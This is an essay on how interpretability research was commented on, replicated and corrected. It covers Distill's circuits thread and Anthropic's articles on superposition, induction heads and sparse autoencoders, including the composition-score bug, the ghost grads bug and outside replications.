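Distill published its 2019 comments in one batch, three months after the paper appeared. For the circuits thread, the editors wanted to publish experts' comments more continuously, among the articles. The thread had nine articles, the last in April 2021, but very little of the promised commentary was published.

### The circuits thread

In *Zoom In*, which opened the thread, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) argued that networks contain meaningful features, that researchers can understand the circuits connecting them, and that the same features and circuits form in different networks. They admitted that their evidence for the third claim was anecdotal. They also argued that claims about circuits are falsifiable, because anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of editing its weights. This gave critics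 plenty to challenge, but the article carries no comment. Neither do two of the thread's detailed studies of neurons, *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) and *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (Schubert, Voss and colleagues, 2021).

An expert comment accompanies *Branch Specialization* (Voss et al., 2021). Some networks split a layer into parallel branches that cannot exchange information until they rejoin, and Voss and colleagues found that neurons with similar functions cluster in the same branch. In one layer of InceptionV1, all nine neurons that distinguish black-and-white from colour were in a branch with only 32 of the layer's 256 neurons. They put the probability of this happening by chance at less than one in 100 million. They also noted that this branch uses larger filters than its neighbours, which is a possible confounder.

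The comment is by Matthew Nolan and Ian Hawes, neuroscientists at the University of Edinburgh. They were struck that specialisation emerged without branch-specific rules, since many neuroscientists would expect each area of the cortex to need its own developmental mechanism. They asked whether tuning the units in each branch differently would improve performance, and suggested disrupting particular units to imitate the early stages of Alzheimer's disease. Their friendly and interesting comment took the findings as given, did not discuss the filters, and made no corrections.

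The sharper criticism came in private. Olah and colleagues thank neuroscientists for pointing out methodological weaknesses, and credit Brian Wandell with pressing them in 2019 about not using tuning curves. These plot how a neuron's response changes as one property of the stimulus varies. The later studies of curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors both use tuning curves. Distill also had an open Slack channel for the project. Cammarata and colleagues reported more than 300 members in 2020, and more than 600 when they published *Curve Circuits* (2021). Several members gave detailed feedback on drafts. Readers can see only a line or two about this criticism in the acknowledgements, which seldom describe the mistakes.

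Researchers sometimes pointed out problems in their own articles. Cammarata and colleagues noted two large gaps in the angles covered by their curve detectors, and suggested that neurons responding to curves in two orientations helped fill them. Four years later, Gorton (2024) applied a newer method, sparse autoencoders, to the same network and found additional curve detectors in the gaps.

### A model with two equations

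Anthropic's researchers had more success with printed comments. Elhage, Hume and colleagues invited outside researchers to respond to *Toy Models of Superposition*, published on 14 September 2022, and cited the circuits thread and the 2019 discussion as their inspiration. Nobody knows the true features of a real network, so they invented features and trained small networks to store them in superposition.

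The input x is a list of n numbers, one for each feature. Each number is zero with probability S and otherwise random between 0 and 1, so a high S means that features are sparse. The network squeezes the list into m numbers, where m is smaller than n, and then tries to recover the original:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

W is a matrix whose columns are the directions assigned to the features, and b is a list of adjustable offsets. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises the squared error between x and x′, with a larger weight on the more important features.

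Without the ReLU, the network keeps only the m most important features. With it, the network does the same when features are common but stores extra ones when they are rare. Storing the extra features is worthwhile because the ReLU removes negative interference, as in the earlier example of three directions 120 degrees apart.

The simplest case has two features and one dimension. The network can keep the first feature, keep the second, or store both in opposite directions, with weights 1 and −1. If only the first feature is present, at strength 0.8, the opposite arrangement correctly returns 0.8 and 0. If the second is also present, at 0.3, it returns 0.5 and 0 instead of 0.8 and 0.3, so this arrangement works well for features that seldom occur together. Elhage and colleagues varied the sparsity and the importance of the second feature, trained ten networks at each setting, and plotted which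 arrangement the networks learned. The boundaries between arrangements looked sharp, and Elhage and colleagues described them as phase changes, meaning that the best weights jump from one arrangement to another. Calculating the error for each of the three arrangements gave a similar diagram.

Their other main claim was about geometry. They trained networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, and measured the share of a dimension that each feature received:

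D_i = ‖W_i‖² / Σ_j (Ŵ_i · W_j)²

W_i is the direction of feature i, and Ŵ_i is the same direction scaled to length 1. The denominator adds up how much all the features, including i, overlap with that direction. For the three directions at 120 degrees, it is 1 + ¼ + ¼ = 1.5, so each feature gets two-thirds of a dimension. In the trained networks, the values clustered at particular fractions, including ¾, ⅔, ½ and ⅖, which correspond to tetrahedra, triangles, opposite pairs and pentagons. The researchers thought this seemed "too elegant to be true" and was probably at least partly a peculiarity of the toy model.

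### Replications from an early draft

Six of the ten comments on the article report successful replications:

| Who | What they reproduced |
|---|---|
| Kshitij Sachan, Redwood Research | All plots in the sections on basic results and phase changes, and one on geometry |
| Tom McGrath, DeepMind | The experiments on basic results and phase changes |
| Jeffrey Wu and Dan Mossing, OpenAI | Basic results, shares of a dimension, and sudden jumps during training |
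| Spencer Becker-Kahn, Future of Humanity Institute | Key graphs from the basic results, and plots consistent with the geometry |
| Adam Jermyn, Evan Hubinger and Nicholas Schiefer | "Several" results, before trying to reduce superposition |
| Marius Hobbhahn, University of Tübingen | Basic results, and the section on networks with a ReLU in the hidden layer |

Elhage and colleagues released notebooks for some of the main diagrams, but they note that the replicators did not use this code. The replicators wrote their own from scratch, using the description in an early draft. Wu and Mossing found the results "surprisingly easy to replicate". This is the most direct sign so far that clear text makes results easier to check. In most of the other cases, readers who wanted to test a claim had both a good explanation and the original code, so it is hard to tell which helped.

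The article also includes advice for replicators. Elhage and colleagues warn that networks with two hidden dimensions are much harder to train than networks with three, and say they had to fit each one several times and keep the best. Without this advice, someone who trained a single network might well have got a distorted pentagon and concluded that the geometry was wrong.

The replications are weaker evidence about clear writing in general. The model has two equations and the data come from a random number generator, so a competent programmer could probably have rebuilt it even from a dull paper. The early replicators had also discussed the preliminary results with the authors and could presumably have asked about anything unclear. Hobbhahn's comment refers to an article from January 2023, so the remark about an early draft may not apply to his work.

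The replicators also concentrated on the easiest parts. No comment specifically mentions replicating two other experiments by Elhage and colleagues. In one, they found that as superposition formed, networks became more than three times as vulnerable to adversarial examples. This was an early version of the superposition account of adversarial examples discussed above. In the other, they trained networks to compute absolute values while the features were in superposition.

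### A replication with different numbers

The limits of working from text are clearer in the follow-up article, *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, by Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023). They trained the same kind of network on limited data with 10,000 features, each present one time in a thousand. Networks trained on few examples memorised them, giving each example its own direction, while those trained on many learned the features instead. In between, test error rose with more data before falling, a pattern called double descent.

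Jermyn repeated the experiment for networks with two hidden dimensions and found the same three regimes, but his numbers were quite different:

| | Henighan and colleagues | Jermyn |
|---|---|---|
| Networks start to learn features | 5,000 examples | 20,000 examples |
| Intermediate regime begins | about 700 examples | about 100 examples |
| Highest test error in the intermediate regime | about 1.01 | up to 5,000 |

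Jermyn's worst networks had much higher test error than those of Henighan and colleagues. Henighan and colleagues scaled every input so that its squares add up to 1, so a network that always output zeros would have an error of exactly 1. Their worst networks did only slightly worse than that. Jermyn wrote that, as far as he could tell, he had trained his models exactly as the text described. Henighan and colleagues suspected that some setting differed but did not know which. They were not very concerned, because they cared only about whether the transition existed.

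Their conclusion is probably safe. Hobbhahn also found double descent after reducing both the sparsity and the number of features tenfold, and again with other loss functions. Jermyn was able to reproduce the phenomenon from the description, but not the numbers, and the description wasn't enough for anyone to explain why they differed. Running the two programs side by side would have been a better way to find out.

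Jermyn also asked what determines the amount of data at which networks start to learn features. Henighan and colleagues suggested that memorisation might fail because training penalises large weights, or that the data might need to include each feature several times in different combinations. When Jermyn changed the penalty, the transition still happened at the same amount of data. When he changed how often features appeared, the transition moved as the second explanation predicted, happening once each feature had appeared about ten times. The pattern was less clear in networks with more hidden dimensions. Henighan and colleagues had offered the first explanation only in conversation, so Jermyn's result did not correct anything they had published, but it kept them from pursuing a mistaken idea.

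### McGrath's exact solution

Among the comments on the 2022 article, McGrath's comes closest to a correction. Elhage and colleagues had calculated the errors for three fixed arrangements of two features in one dimension. McGrath let the two weights take any values and solved for the expected error exactly, leaving out the offsets b. McGrath removed the ReLU from the integral by integrating only over inputs for which its argument is positive.

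He found an arrangement the authors had not expected, in which both weights are about 1/√2. The network then stores the sum of the two features and returns half of it for each. He called this the "confused feature" regime. It occurs when features are common and both are important.

The advantage can be checked by hand for two equally important features that are always present. Dropping one feature or storing them in opposite directions, with weights 1 and −1, gives an average squared error of 1/3, while storing their sum gives 1/12. But this comparison depends on leaving out the offsets. A network with offsets can drop one feature and always output its average value, ½, which also gives an error of 1/12. The confused arrangement may therefore matter less in the original model, which has offsets, than in McGrath's simplified version.

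His analysis of the boundaries matters more. Comparing three fixed arrangements will always show a jump where the best one changes, because the comparison includes nothing in between. When McGrath let the weights vary, he found that at one of the transitions the best weights change gradually with sparsity, which explained a blurry region in the article's diagram. The transition between opposite directions and the confused arrangement still appeared to be a jump. So there are some phase changes, but the general statement that the best weights change discontinuously was too broad.

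This is a narrowing, in the terms used earlier. The authors thanked McGrath for a "clarification", much as Engstrom and colleagues had described their response to Nakkiran, and wrote that they hadn't realised the confused arrangement could be a solution when the features were uncorrelated. McGrath's comment appears below the claim it narrows, which helps readers who get that far, but it is less prominent than a correction notice like the one Anthropic attached to an earlier article, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*.

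### Other activation functions and the missing proof

Sachan reported that the phase diagrams look quite different when other activation functions replace the ReLU, and that some of these functions seem to produce more superposition than others. The boundaries in the article therefore describe one small network with one activation function, and Elhage and colleagues had not claimed that they would be the same everywhere. They wrote that Redwood's analysis had significantly advanced their understanding. Redwood's researchers later published it in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, using a slightly different toy model.

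Fred Zhang, a PhD student at Berkeley, explained something that the authors had noticed but not proved. They had written that the features' shares of a dimension seem to add up to the number of dimensions when the features are "packed efficiently" in some sense. Zhang pointed out that the shares are closely related to *leverage scores*, which statisticians and computer scientists use to measure how much each row of a matrix matters. The leverage score of feature i is

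τ_i = max over x of (W_i · x)² / Σ_j (W_j · x)²

where x can be any direction of length 1. It is a theorem that leverage scores add up to the rank of the matrix, which here is normally the number of hidden dimensions. If one chooses x to be the feature's own direction, the fraction becomes exactly D_i. A feature's share can therefore never exceed its leverage score, and the shares can never add up to more than the number of dimensions.

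They reach that total when the directions are evenly spread. For the triangle, the denominator is 1.5 whichever way x points, so the best choice of x is the feature's own direction, and the leverage score is two-thirds, the same as the share. The three shares add up to 2. Two features of length 1 in a plane, 60 degrees apart, each get a share of 1/(1 + ¼) = 0.8, for a total of only 1.6. Zhang thus gave the vague phrase "packed efficiently" a precise meaning, and no claim turned out to be false. He could do this because the authors had written down the definition and admitted that they did not fully understand the pattern.

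Other commentators built on the toy model. Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, at the AI company Conjecture, generated their own artificial features and trained a sparse autoencoder on mixtures of them. The autoencoder recovered features almost identical to the originals, though their first attempts on a small language model were inconclusive. Anthropic later used the method in *Towards Monosemanticity*, which outsiders replicated. Jermyn, Hubinger and Schiefer looked for ways to train toy networks without superposition, and found that, at least in some limits, this might not reduce performance.

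### Othello, and a correction to a different paper

Elhage and colleagues assumed throughout that networks represent features as directions, so that a weighted sum of the activations is enough to read a feature. In a comment, Neel Nanda describes a test of this assumption, called the *linear representation hypothesis*, on a network that plays the board game Othello.

Kenneth Li, Martin Wattenberg and colleagues had trained a transformer to predict the next move in games made up of random legal moves, without ever showing it a board. They then trained *probes*, small models that predict a piece of information from a network's activations. A probe with one hidden layer predicted with high accuracy whether each square was empty, black or white. The researchers also altered the activations until the probe indicated a different board. The transformer then predicted moves that were legal on that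 board, even if no legal game could have reached it. It therefore seemed to represent the board and use it. But linear probes, which take only weighted sums of the activations, failed to recover the board. Nanda considered this significant evidence against the linear representation hypothesis.

Chris Olah, who co-wrote the superposition article, argued that the network might still be using directions, but for a different set of features. Nanda independently had the same idea and confirmed it. The transformer predicts moves for both players and represents each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. Once Nanda labelled the squares "mine" and "theirs" instead of "black" and "white", linear probes worked.

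To see why the original labels failed, suppose an activation is +1 for a disc belonging to the player about to move and −1 for an opponent's disc. A black disc then gives +1 on Black's turns and −1 on White's, and a white disc gives the reverse. Over a whole game, both average roughly zero, and no weighted sum of this activation and a signal for whose turn it is will separate black from white. The first team's probe succeeded because it had a hidden layer, which can combine the two signals nonlinearly.

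Nanda's comment therefore corrects the Othello paper, although it appears under an article about superposition. Li, Wattenberg and colleagues correctly found that linear probes fail on black and white, but they wrongly inferred from this that the network does not represent the board linearly. The correction added support for the superposition article.

The superposition article stated the hypothesis plainly enough for a result to contradict it, which probably helped bring about the correction. The people involved were also unusually close to one another. Wattenberg co-wrote both publications, and Olah made his prediction informally, before anyone had run the test. Nanda says that he reached the idea on his own. An awkward result prompted the correction because it bothered people who cared about the hypothesis, and the network was simple enough for one person to investigate.

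Nanda presents the episode as a real test that the hypothesis could have failed. Its supporters could have proposed other features if "mine" and "theirs" had not worked, which is a fair worry about any hypothesis that does not specify the features in advance. But the new labels were simple and followed from how the game works. Nanda also edited the board by moving the activations along the directions his linear probe had found, and the transformer played legal moves on the edited board. He called this evidence circumstantial, but it is more than one would expect from labels chosen only to rescue a theory.

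### Who got to comment

Elhage and colleagues had already discussed their preliminary results with the first commentators. Two of the article's authors wrote one of the ten comments, in which they report that the geometry becomes cleaner when more features compete for space. Another comment has three writers, one of whom is also an author of the article. Nobody reports a failed replication. In 2019, by contrast, Distill's editors chose the commentators for a paper by other people, and both Goh and Nakkiran disputed parts of its argument.

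The good replication record is still meaningful, because researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind and Redwood had no obvious reason to vouch for Anthropic's results if they couldn't reproduce them. But someone who tried the experiments and failed would probably have told the authors before publication, and the authors would have changed the draft. Something similar happened with the phase changes. In the acknowledgements, the authors say that questions and further work by Sachan and McGrath pushed them to clarify their understanding, partly in the article and partly in ways it does not capture. Any errors fixed in the draft this way have no correction time.

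## Corrections issued by the authors themselves

Anthropic's researchers have corrected several of their own articles that depend on trained language models and private software. In the most serious cases, the fault was in code that readers never saw, so even clear writing could not have exposed it. Most of Anthropic's articles depend on such models and software, which readers cannot easily rebuild. Outsiders could rebuild the toy models of superposition from two equations, so a bug in the original code would probably have made their results differ from the published ones.

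### The wrong norm in the Framework article

In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) analyzed small transformers that contain little besides attention heads. They discovered *induction heads*, which look for an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy whatever came after it. If a text has already mentioned "Harry Potter", an induction head at the next "Harry" finds the first one and raises the probability of "Potter".

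An induction head relies on a head in an earlier layer. Where it attends depends on how well a *query* at the current position matches a *key* at each earlier position. The earlier head copies each word's identity one position forward, so the key at "Potter" includes the information that "Harry" came before it, and the query at the second "Harry" matches that key. Elhage and colleagues called this K-composition because the later head builds its key from the earlier head's output. In Q-composition, the later head builds its query from that output, and in V-composition it builds its *value*, the information that it copies.

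To see which heads in a two-layer model worked together, they gave every pair a score. For K-composition it was

‖W_QK W_OV‖ / (‖W_QK‖ ‖W_OV‖)

where W_OV describes what the earlier head reads and writes, and W_QK describes how the later head compares queries with keys. The bars stand for the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. If the later head ignores everything the earlier one writes, the product is zero. They then subtracted the score they would expect from random matrices.

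These matrices are large but have a simple structure. In a typical model from the article, each has 768 rows and 768 columns, but is the product of two thin matrices that are only 64 wide or 64 high. The team wrote a library that kept the thin factors separate and reordered them so that the final product was small. For the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) and the nonzero eigenvalues, this is valid, because AB and BA always agree. The library did the same for the Frobenius norm, where it is not valid. A small example is

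A = [[0, 1], [0, 0]] and B = [[1, 0], [0, 0]]

B keeps the first of two numbers and sets the second to zero. A discards the first number and moves the second into its place. Applying B and then A gives zero, so AB has norm 0. Applying A and then B gives BA = A, which has norm 1. Both products have trace 0 and no nonzero eigenvalues, so comparing traces or eigenvalues would not distinguish them. If B is an early head that writes only to the first coordinate and A is a later head that reads only the second, A receives nothing from B, but the reordered product gives the pair a positive score.

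A correct shortcut would have been to compute ‖PQ‖² as the trace of PᵀP·QQᵀ. When P is tall and thin and Q is short and wide, this is a smaller calculation, because PᵀP and QQᵀ are both only 64 by 64.

Chris Olah, who wrote the correction, explained that the library had moved a factor from one end of the intended product, W_Qᵀ W_K W_O W_V, to the other, giving, for example, W_K W_O W_V W_Qᵀ. In this version, W_K W_O is large if the later head's key reads what the earlier head writes, and W_V W_Qᵀ is large if the earlier head copies the kind of information that the later head's query looks for. An induction head needs both, since it searches for the current word among the copied ones. The faulty score therefore responded strongly to induction heads and filtered out other kinds of composition.

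The original diagram showed significant composition with only one first-layer head, which mainly attends to the previous word. That link is just as important in the corrected diagram, but two of the induction heads also rely on a head that attends to the last several words. Elhage and colleagues had mentioned such complicated arrangements only in other models. The correction narrows the claim by showing that this model contains more than the simplest version of the mechanism, but it leaves the account of how induction heads work intact.

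Much of the other evidence did not depend on the faulty score. The heads behaved as predicted on random words repeated three times, where knowing which words usually go together is no help. The researchers had also checked one of their conclusions by removing the effects of V-composition, which made the model little worse, as they expected. They stressed that this check covered only V-composition, and the main omission turned out to be in K-composition.

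The bug is also relevant to a possible circularity they had discussed in the article. They chose heads with large K-composition and then tested them partly by K-composition again. They answered that the test concerned the sign of the eigenvalues, which a large score does not determine. The bug made the selection and the test more closely related than they realised, since the reordered product has the same nonzero eigenvalues as the original. But their answer still holds, because a matrix M has the same norm as −M, whose eigenvalues have the opposite signs.

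### When the notice appeared, and who found the bug

The correction is undated, but it probably appeared between February and 24 May 2023, 14 to 17 months after the article. It follows a summary of later research "as of February 2023", and Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* lists the Framework article among those with recently added comments. The date range is an inference, because the new comment could have been the research summary alone.

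Olah wrote that the team "became aware of a bug" after publication but did not say who found it. The acknowledgements thank Ken Kahn and Tuomas Oikarinen for reporting typos in the article and its exercises, and Matthew Rahtz for reporting broken links. An outsider who found a bug that changed a figure would presumably have been thanked too, so someone at Anthropic probably found it, but this is a guess.

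A box marked "Correction" appears directly above the faulty diagram, and the comments at the end contain the old and new versions. However, the caption below the diagram still contains the original mistake, describing significant composition with only one first-layer head.

A reader almost certainly could not have found the bug from the text. The formula in the caption was correct, and the appendix recommended the reordering only for eigenvalues, where it works. The resources published with the article include exercises and a library for drawing diagrams, but not the faulty library or the model's weights. Someone who applied the formula to another model would have calculated the right scores for that model. If they had found more composition than in the diagram, they would have had no reason to be suspicious, because they would already have expected this in other models from reading the article.

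Once somebody suspected the code, the clearly written formula helped define the error because it specified exactly what the library should have calculated, though it could not reveal the error.

### Ghost grads

The next case concerns sparse autoencoders, and unfolded much faster. The encoder turns a list of activations x into feature activations f, and the decoder turns these back into an approximation of x:

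f = ReLU(W_e x + b_e)

x′ = W_d f + b_d

Training reduces the squared error between x and x′, with a penalty that keeps most entries of f at zero. A feature is *dead* if it has stopped activating. The value inside its ReLU is then negative for practically every input, and since the ReLU is flat there, small changes to the feature's encoder weights don't affect the error. Gradient descent therefore doesn't adjust those weights, and the feature stays dead, using computing time without contributing anything.

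Anthropic's earlier remedy was *resampling*, which gives dead features new weights during training. In the *Circuits Updates* for January 2024, Adam Jermyn and Adly Templeton proposed a replacement called *ghost grads*, which adds an extra term to the quantity that training minimises. They calculated it as follows:

1. Run the autoencoder normally and record the residual x − x′, the part of the input it failed to reconstruct.
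2. Run it again with only the dead features, defined as those that have not activated for two million tokens (words or pieces of words). Replace their ReLU with an exponential function.
3. Scale the output of the dead features to half the length of the residual.
4. Measure the squared error between this output and the residual.
5. Scale that error to the same size as the ordinary reconstruction error, and add it to the total.

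The exponential lets training revive a dead feature. If the value inside the function is −2, a ReLU outputs 0 and has slope 0, but the exponential's output and slope are both about 0.14, so training can push the value up. Step 3 deliberately makes the combined output too short. When that output points roughly towards the residual, lengthening it reduces the error, which requires making the features more active. The method therefore tends to revive dead features and turn them towards the autoencoder's remaining error.

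Jermyn and Templeton reported that ghost grads left very few dead features, often none, and performed at least as well as resampling for the same number of live features. The method roughly doubled the computation, but they thought this was often worthwhile because more than half the features in a very large autoencoder could die even with resampling.

A month later, in the February update, Tom Conerly reported a bug. The code had marked every feature as dead for an initial period of training, so healthy features had received the extra term too. When the team removed the bug, the results got worse. Conerly also said the team was less confident in the method, which had been a big improvement for one-layer language models but had made little difference in early experiments on larger ones. He added that the team did not have a good understanding of when or why it helped.

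Jermyn and Templeton had therefore tested a slightly different method from the one they described in January. The accidental version was better, so anyone who followed the text carefully would have built the worse one.

The interpretability team at Google DeepMind tried to replicate ghost grads and found that it did worse than resampling. They got competitive results by multiplying the extra term by the proportion of features that were dead. This change seems sensible, because step 5 of the January version makes the extra term as large as the reconstruction error even if only one feature in 100,000 is dead. DeepMind's factor would then make it 100,000 times smaller. The team still saw no compelling reason to give up resampling. The missing bug might explain some of the difference between the two teams' results, but so might their different models and training settings.

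DeepMind also tried some of Anthropic's other February recommendations for training autoencoders. It adopted only one, which was to set beta1 to zero in Adam, a common variant of gradient descent. Beta1 is a parameter that controls how much each step carries over from previous steps, much like the strength of momentum in Goh's article. DeepMind found that setting it to zero sometimes helped and otherwise made no difference.

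In Anthropic's update of 21 March 2024, Templeton and three colleagues wrote that several earlier recommendations no longer gave meaningful improvements after other changes, including bug fixes. The team also added notes to the January and February updates saying that it had changed its views on ghost grads, beta1 and pruning. The researchers maintained that the recommendations had improved the training process they used at the time.

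In the April update, Conerly and colleagues used neither resampling nor ghost grads, because fewer than 1 percent of features were dead at the end of training, even in autoencoders with millions of features. They believed their most important change was to the penalty on feature activations. Decoder vectors, which previously had to have length 1, could now have any length. The penalty multiplied each activation by the length of its vector, so the autoencoder could not reduce the penalty by using small activations and long vectors. They also raised the penalty gradually from zero over the first 5 percent of training, which plausibly gave features time to become useful before the penalty could kill them. They had not tested every change separately, so it is unclear which one made ghost grads unnecessary.

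The January claim is better described as too broad than as false. Ghost grads helped on small language models with one particular training process and with a bug. Readers could not have seen the bug, but they could have found two other weaknesses in the text. The January note did not specify which language models the comparison with resampling covered, and the scaling problem that DeepMind's change addresses follows from step 5. DeepMind's team tested the method by running it, and a clear list of steps presumably made that easier.

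### A missing square root

In the *Circuits Updates* for January 2025, Conerly and colleagues published a newer training recipe as a starting point for outside groups. They later added a line at the top correcting the range for the decoder's random initial weights. They had written −1/n to 1/n, where n is the number of activations in the input, but meant −1/√n to 1/√n.

A missing square root in a recipe can make the starting vector much too short. If each of a vector's n entries is uniformly random between −a and a, the vector's typical length is a√(n/3). With the correct range, where a = 1/√n, this is about 0.58 for any n. With the wrong range, where a = 1/n, it is about 0.58/√n, which for 4,096 activations is about 0.009, or 64 times too short. Training might correct for this difference in starting length.

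A careful reader could have caught this error, because 0.009 is below the range of 0.05 to 1 that the April 2024 recipe used for the starting length of the decoder vectors. The recipe also has a square root in the starting range for the encoder. The correction gives no date and does not name whoever noticed the mistake.

The page seems to contain two more slips, neither of which has a correction notice. Conerly and colleagues give the decoder matrix n rows and o columns, but it should have o rows and m columns to turn m features into o outputs. This is harmless, since a program that used the wrong shape would stop with an error message.

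The other is more interesting because a program would run anyway. The recipe includes a "pre-act loss", a small penalty for features that don't activate, which the researchers found extremely helpful in reducing dead features. It is a simpler way to do what ghost grads did. As printed, the penalty for each feature is

ReLU(θ − f) · ‖w‖

where θ is the threshold the feature must exceed, f is its activation and w is its decoder vector. But the autoencoder sets f to exactly zero whenever the feature is below its threshold. The penalty is then the same whether the feature is just below the threshold or far below it, so it can lower the threshold or shorten the vector but cannot directly push the encoder weights to make the feature fire. The name suggests that the authors meant the value *before* the threshold is applied, which would provide that push. If so, someone who copied the formula faithfully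 would have built something different from what Anthropic used, as with ghost grads.

### Does informality make mistakes cheaper to admit?

A defender of Anthropic's practice could reply that readers don't need to find every fault if authors report their own, and that an informal format makes this easier. Researchers lose little by withdrawing a result they presented as informally as a remark at a lab meeting. DeepMind's team deliberately copied the format and warned that they expected at least some of their results to be wrong.

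The dates fit this view. Conerly reported the ghost grads bug 31 days after the proposal, while the Framework notice took more than a year. A monthly update also gives researchers a place for a paragraph that wouldn't justify its own article. When they revise a formal paper, they tend to cut details such as a bug that turned out to help.

But a simpler explanation for the difference in speed is that Anthropic's researchers were using ghost grads in their current work and changing the code every few weeks, so they were likely to run into the bug. The composition diagram was finished work, so nobody had much reason to recalculate it. The Framework article also shows that researchers who know about a mistake can admit it prominently in a polished article.

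Informal publishing makes it easier to publish mistakes as well as to admit them. Before writing a formal paper, the inventors of ghost grads might have tested the method on larger models, and DeepMind might not have spent time on something they were about to drop. But DeepMind's own results would have been harder to publish without a similar format, since DeepMind released them as material that did not yet meet its bar for a paper.

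The corrections are also scattered across several updates. The note on the January page links to the March update, which reports that ghost grads no longer helps. The note does not mention the February update, which describes the bug, so a reader who follows the link won't learn that the published description never matched the code.

### Changes of view

Many other passages in the updates revise earlier work without correcting an error. Tom Henighan defended this kind of revision in the April 2024 update with the example of caloric, an invisible fluid that scientists once believed carried heat. Sadi Carnot used this mistaken theory to develop the principle that still underlies the theory of heat engines. Henighan thought that experiments might well disprove the superposition hypothesis too, but that it could still be useful. If he is right, abandoning a theory does not show that publishing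 it was a mistake, and counting every such change as a correction would penalise researchers for revising their views as they learn more.

The July 2024 update contains three kinds of revision. One is a change of priorities, in which no earlier claim was wrong. In an essay on the field's remaining hurdles, Olah wrote that a year earlier he would have called superposition the most important open problem, but after rapid progress with sparse autoencoders he saw five further hurdles.

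His note on linear representations is closer to a correction. He called the definition in *Toy Models of Superposition* confusing because it combined two claims. The first is that each feature is a single direction, and the second is that features behave linearly, meaning that their representations add together and a stronger feature is a longer vector. Work by Engels and colleagues on features with several dimensions had made the difference clear to him. For example, a network might arrange the days of the week in a circle, with midnight on Tuesday between Tuesday and Wednesday. This feature needs more than one direction, but it can still add to other features and vary in strength.

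Olah now considered linear behaviour the important claim. He thought most existing methods would need little change if features had several dimensions, but that the field would have to start over if features did not behave linearly. He also argued that the Othello result still counted as evidence, since a probe for a single property tests linear behaviour whether or not that property is part of something larger.

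This is a clarification in the earlier sense. The fault was that the definition assumed one direction per feature, which readers could see from the original text without code or weights. Elhage and colleagues had even promised an appendix on features with several dimensions, but they never published it. The team took 22 months to say publicly that the definition was confusing, and did so after an outside paper prompted them.

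The third revision also concerns the Framework article. Elhage and colleagues had shown, in tables, that heads in a one-layer model learn patterns such as "keep … in mind", in which an earlier word and the current word together raise the probability of the next. When Nicholas Turner and three colleagues at Anthropic tried to reproduce the tables, they found them "unexpectedly sensitive to subtle issues in training transformers". In their best runs, about 25 to 75 percent of the entries were interpretable, in addition to many that simply copied a word. They warned that anyone who found less than about 10 percent of entries interpretable might be interpreting mirages.

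They eventually reproduced the result, but it took effort, even though they worked for the same company as the original authors and had one of them, Olah, as their editor. An outsider with only the article would have found it harder and might have concluded that the original tables were wrong. The article was clear about what the tables meant, but readers also needed to know which details of training mattered, and the authors themselves may not have known that in 2021.

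In the July 2025 update, Olah restated the Framework article's ideas in terms of features. In 2021, the team could not extract features from superposition, so it relied on eigenvalues and took positive ones as a sign that a head copies words. In the new version, a copying head turns each feature X into a matching feature, "say X", which makes the model output X. In a table with the X features along one side and the "say X" features along the other, the large positive numbers should lie on the diagonal, and such a matrix has positive eigenvalues. An induction head works similarly, except that it matches X at the current position with "the previous word was X" at an earlier one.

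This explains why the old measure worked and withdraws nothing. The original authors had already warned that positive eigenvalues do not prove that a head copies. For example, the matrix [[−1, −4], [2, 5]] has positive eigenvalues, 1 and 3, but its first diagonal entry is −1, so the first word would make itself less likely.

A few days later, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) reinterpreted the toy model of superposition in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*. They treated the product WᵀW as a set of connections between features, rather than asking how the network stores features. For the three directions at 120 degrees, WᵀW is a table with 1 on the diagonal and −0.5 everywhere else. The 1s are real connections that let each feature pass through the network, while the −0.5s are *interference weights*, which exist only because the features have to share two dimensions. Someone who read the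 table as a circuit might wrongly conclude that the network had learned that each feature is evidence against the other two.

They argued that the same thing had probably happened in *Towards Monosemanticity*, in which Anthropic extracted features from a real one-layer model and compared the connections of similar features across two separately trained models. Some connections agreed, while others looked unrelated. Olah and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained two toy models with 100 features in 20 dimensions. The real connections were strongly positive in both models, while the interference weights in one were independent of those in the other. In the real model, however, the two kinds of weight overlapped in size for at least one feature, so researchers can't remove the interference by ignoring small weights.

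No earlier measurement was wrong here either. The team had worried about interference weights since before it published the toy models, so the idea was older than its publication date suggests. Readers already had what they needed to reach the same interpretation, because the 2023 article included the puzzling comparison and the 2022 article gave the equation for the toy model. Olah and colleagues asked readers to treat the team's conclusions with low confidence.

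The updates from 2026 add little. Anthropic's feed lists two by July. The May update concerns understanding features through their downstream connections. In the June update, Der and colleagues introduced autoencoders that work on the average of a whole conversation turn, but they did not correct earlier results. In May 2026, Anthropic also described an induction head that responds to loose matches in poetry. The loose matching affects only where the head attends, and it then copies just as an ordinary induction head does. The Framework article had already allowed for approximate matches, so this finding adds detail to its account of induction heads without contradicting it.

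## Criticism from readers who reworked the published results

Anthropic's models are private, but outsiders can try its methods on open models and reexamine its published figures. Readers did both after *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), and two 2025 articles on circuit tracing.

### Features that almost never fire

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained sparse autoencoders on a one-layer language model with 512 neurons. Many of the neurons respond to unrelated things. One responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. They mainly claimed that the autoencoder's features are much easier to interpret than the neurons. One of the researchers scored features and neurons on a 14-point scale without knowing which was which. The median neuron scored 0 and the median feature scored 12.

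Bricken and colleagues left 460 of the 4,096 features in their main dictionary out of this analysis. Of these, 168 were dead, and 292 fired on fewer than one token in a million. The rare features formed a separate cluster, and almost none were interpretable. In an appendix, they wrote that the cluster seemed to be an artefact of training the autoencoder and not a property of the language model, but they didn't know what caused it. In very wide dictionaries, most features ended up in the cluster.

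Neel Nanda, who was invited to comment, trained his own autoencoder on an open one-layer model. The core results seemed to replicate, and six of the first eight ordinary features he examined looked interpretable. However, about 60 percent of his features were in the cluster of rarely active features, compared with 7 percent in the original dictionary. The two figures are not directly comparable, because he set the cut-off at one token in 10,000 and used a simpler method to reset features during training.

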